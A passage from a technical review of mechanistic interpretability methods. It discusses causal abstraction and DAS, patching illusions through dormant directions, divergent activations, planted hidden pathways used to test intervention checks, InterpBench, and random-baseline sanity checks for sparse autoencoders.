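Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test couldn't determine which of them the network uses, or where.

The count of readings overstates the disagreement, because some readings differ only in cases that never arise. In another of the team's XOR networks, one circuit has 24 readings. In the first, the output neuron computes "not $A$" from two earlier neurons, $A$ and $B$, and in the second it computes "$B$ and not $A$". These differ only when $A$ and $B$ are both 0, which none of the four inputs produces. The test for readings didn't include interventions, so setting both neurons to 0 might still rule one of them out. The 159 matches are stronger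 evidence, since they had already passed an intervention test. That search also covered only sets of neurons, so allowing rotated subspaces could add more matches.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates didn't clearly reduce it further. A language model is both much larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger. The team did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

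### What each reply costs

The proof doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, because a rotation can't send each mixture of coordinates to a separately chosen activation. But a linear search may miss variables that the model encodes in other ways. It can handle weekdays arranged in a circle, since a rotation can isolate the circle's plane. But suppose a layer encodes whether two words match by giving two coordinates the same sign if they do and opposite signs if they don't. The matches then lie at two opposite corners of a square and the mismatches at the other two, so no single direction separates them. A one-dimensional search could fail even though the information is there. Because a linear search assumes linear encoding, using it as evidence that models encode concepts linearly would be circular.

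Linear maps can produce false positives too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but has no outgoing weights and so can't affect anything. Suppose the model also has a direction for number, at −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, which controls the choice between "is" and "are". Patching the direction halfway between the two, from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", moves the activation from $(-1,\ -0.5)$ to $(0,\ 0.5)$, and the verb becomes "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

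The team found such "parasite features" in real models by running DAS on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Parasite features differ from dormant pathways because the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, whereas in a dormant pathway the patch activates a direction that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

Another reply is to weigh accuracy against the map's complexity, preferring a simple map with a good score to a complex map with a perfect one. This would have helped with Pythia, where untrained models needed more complex maps than trained ones. But researchers haven't agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and the theory gives no way to choose between, say, a rotation that scores 0.92 and a two-layer map that scores 0.99. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a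 probe should be, and never resolved it. They could at least show how much of the score comes from the map by reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity for both the trained model and an untrained copy.

Demanding generalisation is more promising, because a lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. Sutter, Minder and colleagues confirmed this with non-linear maps that worked on new pairs of sentences but had low IIA when the test sentences used names that the training sentences did not. Held-out pairs are therefore too weak a test if they reuse the same words. However, someone must decide how far an alignment ought to generalise, and a failure could mean either that the network lacks the variable or that the map saw too few names to isolate it. Generalisation also can't always single out one explanation. The XOR network has only four noise-free inputs, and all the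 rival explanations already handle them correctly.

The remaining option is to accept several valid explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that one network and one algorithm can have more than one alignment. Some of these alignments may be compatible. For example, a network could hold a variable in one group of neurons and then copy it to another, in which case both locations would be correct. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets us control it.

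But explanations that match on every test so far may differ on the next one. Suppose an engineer wants to monitor a variable that two alignments place in different neurons. If the two groups give different readings on unfamiliar inputs, the choice between them matters, and the original tests provide no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the explanation with the fewest parts would help, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest stricter tests that also require a causal reason for leaving out the rest of the network. For a group found by DAS, researchers could measure completeness by randomising the variable's value in the chosen subspace.

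## Interventions that succeed by a route the model does not use

A patch can change the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts and still provide no evidence of how the model normally works, because it can put the model in a state that no real text produces. DAS is especially prone to this, since it accepts any subspace that gives the right answer when patched.

### A patch along the diagonal

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb, but it is always 0 on real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

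Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces only the part of the base activation $h_b$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of the source activation $h_s$:

$$h'=h_b+(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

Let the base be a singular sentence at (−1, 0) and the source a plural one at (1, 0).

| Patched | New activation | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
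| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal, $v=(0.71,\ 0.71)$ | (0, 1) | Becomes plural |

The base has coordinate −0.71 along the diagonal, and the source has 0.71. The patch therefore adds $1.41\times(0.71,\ 0.71)=(1,\ 1)$ to the base, which turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. If $v$ is at an angle $\alpha$ to the first axis, the second coordinate changes by $2\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that rewards large effects will favour an even mixture of the two directions.

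The neurons of an MLP block allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. For example, if two neurons have the same output vector, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the output.

### Name order and facts

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differed only in which name came first, so a successful patch should make GPT-2 Small predict the wrong name. They ran DAS on the MLP neurons of layer 8 (counting from 0) and on the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. A reduction of more than 100 per cent in the logit difference means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on average.

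| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the layer's MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

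The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal. Most of its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching every neuron in the layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both tests. The S-inhibition heads also write to it on ordinary prompts, as expected from the known circuit.

In a further control, the team computed the patch with an MLP whose weights were random and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. This direction therefore doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

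This happens because the S-inhibition heads send the name order through the residual stream, past the MLP, to the name movers. The MLP reads the stream, so its neurons' activations carry the name order even if the block doesn't use it. The block can also write almost any vector to the stream, including the one that the name movers respond to. DAS can combine the direction that carries the name order with the direction that writes this vector. Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen wherever an unused MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the stream, which is common.

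They found a stronger effect in factual recall. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they ran DAS on GPT-2 XL to find a direction that would make the model answer with the other fact, such as giving one landmark's city when asked about another landmark. Patching these directions often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP layer, or only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, had almost no effect.

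This may explain a puzzle about editing facts. An earlier study by Hase and colleagues had found that changing a layer's weights can replace a fact even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that every patch along one direction has an equivalent edit to the MLP's output matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+a\,q^\top,\qquad a=\big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,Wv,\qquad q\cdot h_b=1$$

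The edit adds exactly $a$ to the block's output on the base activation, as the patch does. In the experiments, the edits succeeded about as often as the patches. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". Geiger is also an author of the paper they are replying to. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, including some that have no effect on the next layer. Training does not make a faithful representation perpendicular to those directions, so a test that penalises any overlap with them will reject good explanations.

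Their example is a network with three neurons at $(x,\ 0,\ x)$ and an output of $2h_2+h_3$. The third neuron carries the input to the output, but its direction, $(0,0,1)$, is the sum of a part that has no effect on the output, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching the neuron from $x=5$ into $x=1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching with only the effective part gives 1.8, so 80 per cent of the change disappears, just as it would if the neuron's role were an illusion.

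That figure comes from using a vector of length 0.45, whereas patching along a direction uses a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the projection changes by 1.79 and each unit adds 2.24 to the output, which gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Makelov and colleagues rescaled their vectors, and claim that this would make the neuron look even worse, but in this example rescaling removes the problem. Their broader point still holds, because other neurons that vary with the concept could make a sound direction fail even the rescaled test. But it doesn't explain the IOI result, because patching all three neurons in the small network also gives 5, whereas patching GPT-2's whole MLP moved the logit difference the wrong way.

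The objections to the experiments are stronger. An interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent would normally count as finding nothing. In an earlier study of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, DAS reached about 85 per cent even on unfamiliar kinds of input. The logit difference can also exaggerate an effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answers.

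The average logit difference was about 3.3, so Makelov and colleagues did not rely on near ties. They also point out that four heads write the signal and three read it, so one component can contribute substantially without flipping the answer. This is a fair defence of the metric, but anyone who required high interchange accuracy would still have rejected the MLP direction.

The factual recall experiment has a different weakness. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. DAS therefore only had to produce one particular answer, and there may be many ways to do that. A direction for "the landmark's city" should also work for landmarks that weren't used to fit it.

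Wu and colleagues' own search found the name order in the same place. Its accuracy was 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in that layer's MLP neurons. The information was spread over a group of attention heads. The most important head alone scored 0 per cent, and the top two together scored less than 20 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent for the output of the whole attention layer.

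The two teams therefore disagree less about GPT-2 than about what to conclude from it. The MLP experiments show that a search can construct a route the model doesn't use, but not how often this happens to researchers who require high accuracy on new examples.

### Leaving the natural distribution

The diagonal patch produced an activation, (0, 1), that never occurs on real inputs. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues compared natural activations with patched ones and reported that this is common.

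Patching a single coordinate can produce an activation that no real input produces. On the idealised weekday circle, every day is at a distance of 1 from the centre, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Copying Wednesday's second coordinate into Monday gives (1, 0.97), which is 1.4 from the centre. If the real activations fill a convex region, coordinate patches are certain to stay inside it only when the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

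The team measured this divergence for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and DAS. They tested the first two on Llama 3 8B and the third on Alpaca. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the modified activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This was true even for SAE reconstruction, which is meant to leave the activation unchanged.

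Divergence is harmless to many claims if the rest of the model ignores it. If $Wv=0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, adding $v$ to the activation changes nothing afterwards. The same is true if later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate and a patch changes its size from 2 to 5. But a patch can also activate a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence pernicious, and demonstrate it with a network that has four inputs and three neurons:

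$$\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\quad \text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\quad \text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three neurons is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two kinds of example. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$, and adding it to a B activation should change the answer to "A".

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Answer |
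|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions work, but the first works only through neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Such a route can also have effects that the experiment doesn't test. In an extended version of the network with a third answer, C, the same intervention produces A in some contexts, but in others it produces C, which no unpatched run would produce in those contexts.

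One proposed safeguard is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations and check whether the effect survives. In this example, both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the first effect depended on divergence. But the second intervention also fails the check, even though it activated only a neuron that A normally uses. The network classifies (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) as B even though it is the average of the two real A activations, so failing this check is weak evidence of a hidden pathway.

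### Keeping patched activations close to real ones

Another approach is to discourage divergence during the search. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual-latent loss to DAS. For each patch, they find natural activations with the values that the patched one should have, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. If a patch should produce "plural subject, past tense", the target is the average activation on real sentences with those two properties. The loss penalises distance from the target and rewards pointing in the same direction:

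$$L_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert h'-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(h',h_{CL})$$

With a small weight on this loss, DAS on Alpaca produced less divergence and was just as accurate. In a synthetic task, a version restricted to the relevant subspace reduced the divergence there from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. It also transferred better to classes that were not in the training data.

Across 30 searches, lower divergence was correlated with better transfer and explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. However, the searches used different losses, so the loss may have improved transfer in some way other than by reducing divergence. The loss also reduces all divergence, whether harmful or harmless, and a small change can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues had no general method for distinguishing harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

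### Planting hidden pathways

Testing such a method requires interventions known to work by the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created them by adding hidden pathways to four models: Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 6.9B. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

Each planted unit reads a direction $u$ from the input $x$ to a later MLP block:

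$$a=\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x-b)$$

Each unit's threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. An intervention that pushes $u\cdot x$ past the threshold activates it. Each modified model has 24 such units. Half read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and the other half read directions in which they hardly vary.

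There are four types of pathway. "Silent" pathways write straight to the residual stream, "hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drive 64. Each of these three pushes at least one unit outside its normal range, so it is visible in single units. "In-range" pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

A patch can mislead even when each neuron's value is one it takes on real inputs. Suppose the output is $h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$, and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on real inputs, so the two cancel. The output is 1 at (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 at (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying only $h_2$ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output becomes −1. The patch reproduces the second activation's output by changing $h_2$, which normally has no net effect.

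Liu and Chen tested subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In 928 configurations, they ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, including full patches, average differences and several forms of DAS. To find false successes, they switched off the planted pathways and checked whether the answer changed back.

### Distance fails as a warning sign

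On the gender task, Liu and Chen found that the patched activation tended to be closer to the nearest natural one in false successes than in genuine ones, so a large distance was not a useful warning sign. They scored such measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models.

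The researchers suggest that a small change to the activations can be enough for a planted pathway to change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This depends partly on how strong they made the planted pathways, and weaker ones might need larger changes. Even so, the result shows that an intervention can move the activations only a small distance and still work through a route the model does not use.

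Their alternative examines what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range at the last token on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range. If $LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ is the value with clamping, the score is

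$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD-LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural }|LD|}$$

Suppose the typical natural logit difference is 4 and an intervention produces 3. If clamping lowers the difference to −1, the score is 1, and the answer depended on abnormal activity. If clamping lowers it only to 2.8, the score is 0.05.

The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC over the four models and two tasks.

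| Measure | Pathways visible in single units | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Amount of unusual later activity | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping each later neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping is more informative than measuring unusual activity because it tests whether the answer depends on that activity. However, the high scores for visible pathways partly follow from the method, because clamping a normally silent unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat these cases as sanity checks.

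In-range pathways are the harder test. For these, Liu and Chen tried projecting each later layer's activations onto a flat approximation to the 30 nearest natural activations before clamping. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. On the gender task, however, the method scored close to chance, with 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. They describe this case as unsolved.

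The scores are also somewhat unstable. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor reduced the number of false successes from 246 to 66 and the clamping test's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

### What DAS does with a hidden pathway

DAS often used the planted pathways when they were available. When Liu and Chen ran it on the gender task in models with visible pathways, those pathways supplied most of the logit difference in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. On the agreement task, they did so in at most 7 per cent of successes in GPT-2, whose own agreement signal is strong, but in up to 76 per cent in Qwen.

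These searches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had considered patching safer. Patching there avoids the problem of an MLP layer that the normal signal bypasses, but it can still activate something unusual in a later layer.

In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual later activity largely corrected the search. The share of gender successes that depended mainly on the pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty didn't help when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carried most of the natural signal. The search then succeeded less often, and at least 92 per cent of its successes with visible pathways still depended mainly on them.

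### Models without planted pathways

The planted pathways show that DAS will use a shortcut if one exists, but they don't show whether ordinary models contain any. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and counted successes with a score above 1. Such cases made up at most 0.8 per cent of successes for full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and there were none in Qwen.

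They also ran restricted DAS, which excludes the direction that ordinary DAS found and one or more of the directions in which natural activations vary most. When they excluded only one of these high-variance directions in Pythia 6.9B, restricted DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes had a score above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a concept's real signal can extend over many directions, so success outside the main direction isn't in itself a sign of an illusion.

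Results differed in Qwen. On agreement, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes had scores above 1 when one direction was excluded, and 47 of 155 when four were, or about 30 per cent. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases occurred at the last token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons pushed outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off, and later layers may react to the clamping itself. Restricted DAS also rarely works in Qwen, where the 154 successes were about 6 per cent of attempts.

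The low rates elsewhere rule out less than they seem to. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80 to 94 per cent of the false successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those through in-range pathways. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can't detect a hidden pathway through attention or at another token.

### Checks an intervention study can report

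An unusual route may be acceptable if the claim is only that changing a direction controls the output, as long as the control also works in other contexts. Claiming that the model itself uses the direction requires evidence about runs without the intervention.

To check a direction in an MLP layer, researchers can patch the whole layer and, separately, only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output. Both tests take little compute. If both effects are much smaller than the effect of patching the full direction, the search has probably combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Researchers can also measure whether the amount of the signal the layer writes varies with the concept's value on real inputs. In GPT-2, the MLP's contribution to the name-order signal hardly varied until the patch. Reporting both interchange accuracy on unseen words and the logit difference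 would address Wu and colleagues' main objections.

Clamping later neurons doesn't replace these comparisons, because it would probably miss the IOI case. There, the patched MLP writes a signal that the name movers normally receive from other heads, not from the MLP, so later activations could all stay within their usual range.

Researchers who patch the residual stream can report both the clamping score and the divergence, and can repeat the patch in contexts where a hidden side effect might change the answer. A low clamping score is more informative if they also plant pathways in the same model and report which kinds of pathway the test detects.

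## Tests with known answers and random baselines

Researchers who plant a hidden pathway in a model know what that part does. They can also build a whole model, or a whole set of activations, to a known design and measure how much of the design a method finds. Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, but researchers can still compare a method with a version of it that has random parts. If the random version scores as well, the score is no evidence that the method works.

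### Programs compiled into transformers

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler decides which component carries out each step, so researchers can compare a proposed circuit with the true one. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition.

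Gupta and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to carry out the same programs, with each program variable assigned to a component of the network. They replaced the variable's value and the component's activation with those from another input, then trained the network to give the same answer as the program. This method uses causal abstraction's interchange test as a training objective.

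That objective alone allows the wrong circuit. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the network has three components, $A=3x$, $B=x$ and $C=x$, with the output $A+2+B-C$. Swapping $A$ from $x=4$ into $x=1$ changes the output from 5 to 14, exactly as the program requires. But swapping only $B$ changes the output from 5 to 8, although $B$ isn't supposed to be in the circuit. Networks trained this way did have influential components outside the circuit, so the team added a second loss:

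$$\sum_{(b,s)}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N_V(b,s)\big)$$

Here $V$ is a component outside the circuit, $N_V(b,s)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $V$ takes its value from $s$, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. The loss penalises any change this swap causes.

The InterpBench collection has 85 models based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until every swap, inside or outside the circuit, gave the right answer on held-out inputs. The known answer is still slightly uncertain, because some components outside the circuit affected the output when they were set to zero instead of swapped. The team accepts that the circuits may not be entirely true, but notes that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

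The team used these 16 models to compare methods that score the connections between components, ranking the methods by their AUROC at separating connections in the true circuit from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had mapped by hand had not shown which of the two was better. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but that may not carry over to other models. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the team had trained them until they performed perfectly.

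The compiled programs are also easy because most have almost no interaction between components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the model in all 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of different components usually just add up. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the counterfactual changes, for example by comparing two counts.

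These measurements were made on the compiled programs, not on the networks trained to imitate them. The trained networks probably have the same problem, because an interaction is calculated from the outputs of four runs (clean, counterfactual, noised and denoised), and training pushes all four towards the program's outputs. Each network also performs only one small task. Failing on these models is a serious problem for a method, but passing doesn't guarantee that it would find the backup heads in GPT-2.

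### Features hidden in synthetic activations

Synthetic activations can test SAEs well, unlike InterpBench, whose models have too few features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, so its size and sparsity were right for perfect recovery.

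They compared four designs. TopK fixes the number of active features for each example, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the total for a batch, so some examples can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of its feature list as well as from the whole list, so general concepts tend to come first.

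When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

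Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every example leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also report that this advantage did not carry over to real activations, where SAEs with random parts remained competitive with trained ones for TopK as well as for the other designs.

In the second setting, which produced the 7 to 9 per cent figure, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. An SAE that finds only common features can therefore explain much of the variance but would be useless for finding a rare concept. Uneven frequencies don't explain the failures in the first setting, where every feature was equally common.

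However, the first setting is very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. If every strength is 1, the 20 active features add noise of about $\sqrt{20}\times0.1\approx0.45$ to the reading of any other feature. With a signal of 1, about 40 inactive features would typically have higher readings than a given active feature. An SAE's encoder does little more than take these readings and apply a cutoff, so it can't reliably identify the 20 active features. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned.

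Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a less crowded test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average 34 features are active at once, for which the same calculation gives noise of about 0.21. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to a hierarchy in which a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when "dog" is. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 features because they expect SAEs for language models to also have fewer features than the true number.

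The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features in this test. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so nearly all the information was available to a linear classifier. Real concepts may lie on curves, but the features in this test didn't, so curvature can't be the only reason SAEs fail.

A matching pursuit SAE picks one feature, subtracts its contribution, then picks the next. In the test, it had the best reconstruction of any design but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers increased the overlap between the true features, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

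It remains unclear which design is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, although they did not test TopK. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark and found Matryoshka the worst and TopK the best. The two teams used different settings and different measures of recovery, either of which could explain the disagreement.

### SAEs with random parts

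Real activations come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to activate each one.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for deciding when each feature is active, while the thresholds and feature directions are learned.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

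They trained each version on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the SAEs had 73,728 features. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe a feature from texts that activated it, and another use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one about 0.87. They also trained sparse probes on either the best SAE feature or the best five.

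The causal editing test came from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities. To change which country the model places Paris in, a learned mask selects SAE features at the token "Paris" and replaces their values with those at "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that its people speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the chosen attribute and for preserving the others.

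| BatchTopK SAE, layer 12 | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as 0.69 for the baseline against 0.72 for the trained SAE on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything.

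The probing result is easier to explain, because with more than 70,000 features, one will probably correlate with almost any concept by chance. The frozen decoder also has a trained encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and neither probing nor the interpretability score depends directly on the feature's direction.

The editing result is weaker than it looks, because the soft-frozen directions aren't really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $d_0$ has the form

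$$d=0.8\,d_0+0.6\,u$$

where training can choose any direction $u$ perpendicular to $d_0$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range. However, the soft-frozen direction can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this layer. That could be enough for a successful edit. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely frozen directions it was 0.55, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every attribute. Learned directions do seem to matter for editing.

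In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. We can learn little from those comparisons, since none of the edits did much better than doing nothing. Across all the models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, though many of the gaps are small.

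One objection is that SAE features might be meaningful in groups even if they aren't individually. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the best baselines came within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained SAEs when the probe used five features. But in the table the gap to the best baseline grows from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five, so the trained features may combine somewhat better. The five features were also the best individual ones, not a group that a method had found from its joint activity.

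### Can the benchmarks tell SAEs apart?

The closest thing to a published reply is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. SAEBench includes the probing and editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin describes the audit as complementary to the random baselines and doesn't dispute them.

Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE, so any variation had to come from the test. For probing with one feature, a difference between two single runs had to be at least 0.035 to be reliable. The main gap Korznikov and colleagues reported between trained and frozen SAEs was 0.03. The comparison isn't exact, because they averaged three runs and used different SAEs, though Chanin's was for the same layer of the same model. Still, a test this noisy could easily miss a real advantage of training. A newer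 version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, could detect differences of 0.004. It would be useful to repeat the frozen comparison with this version.

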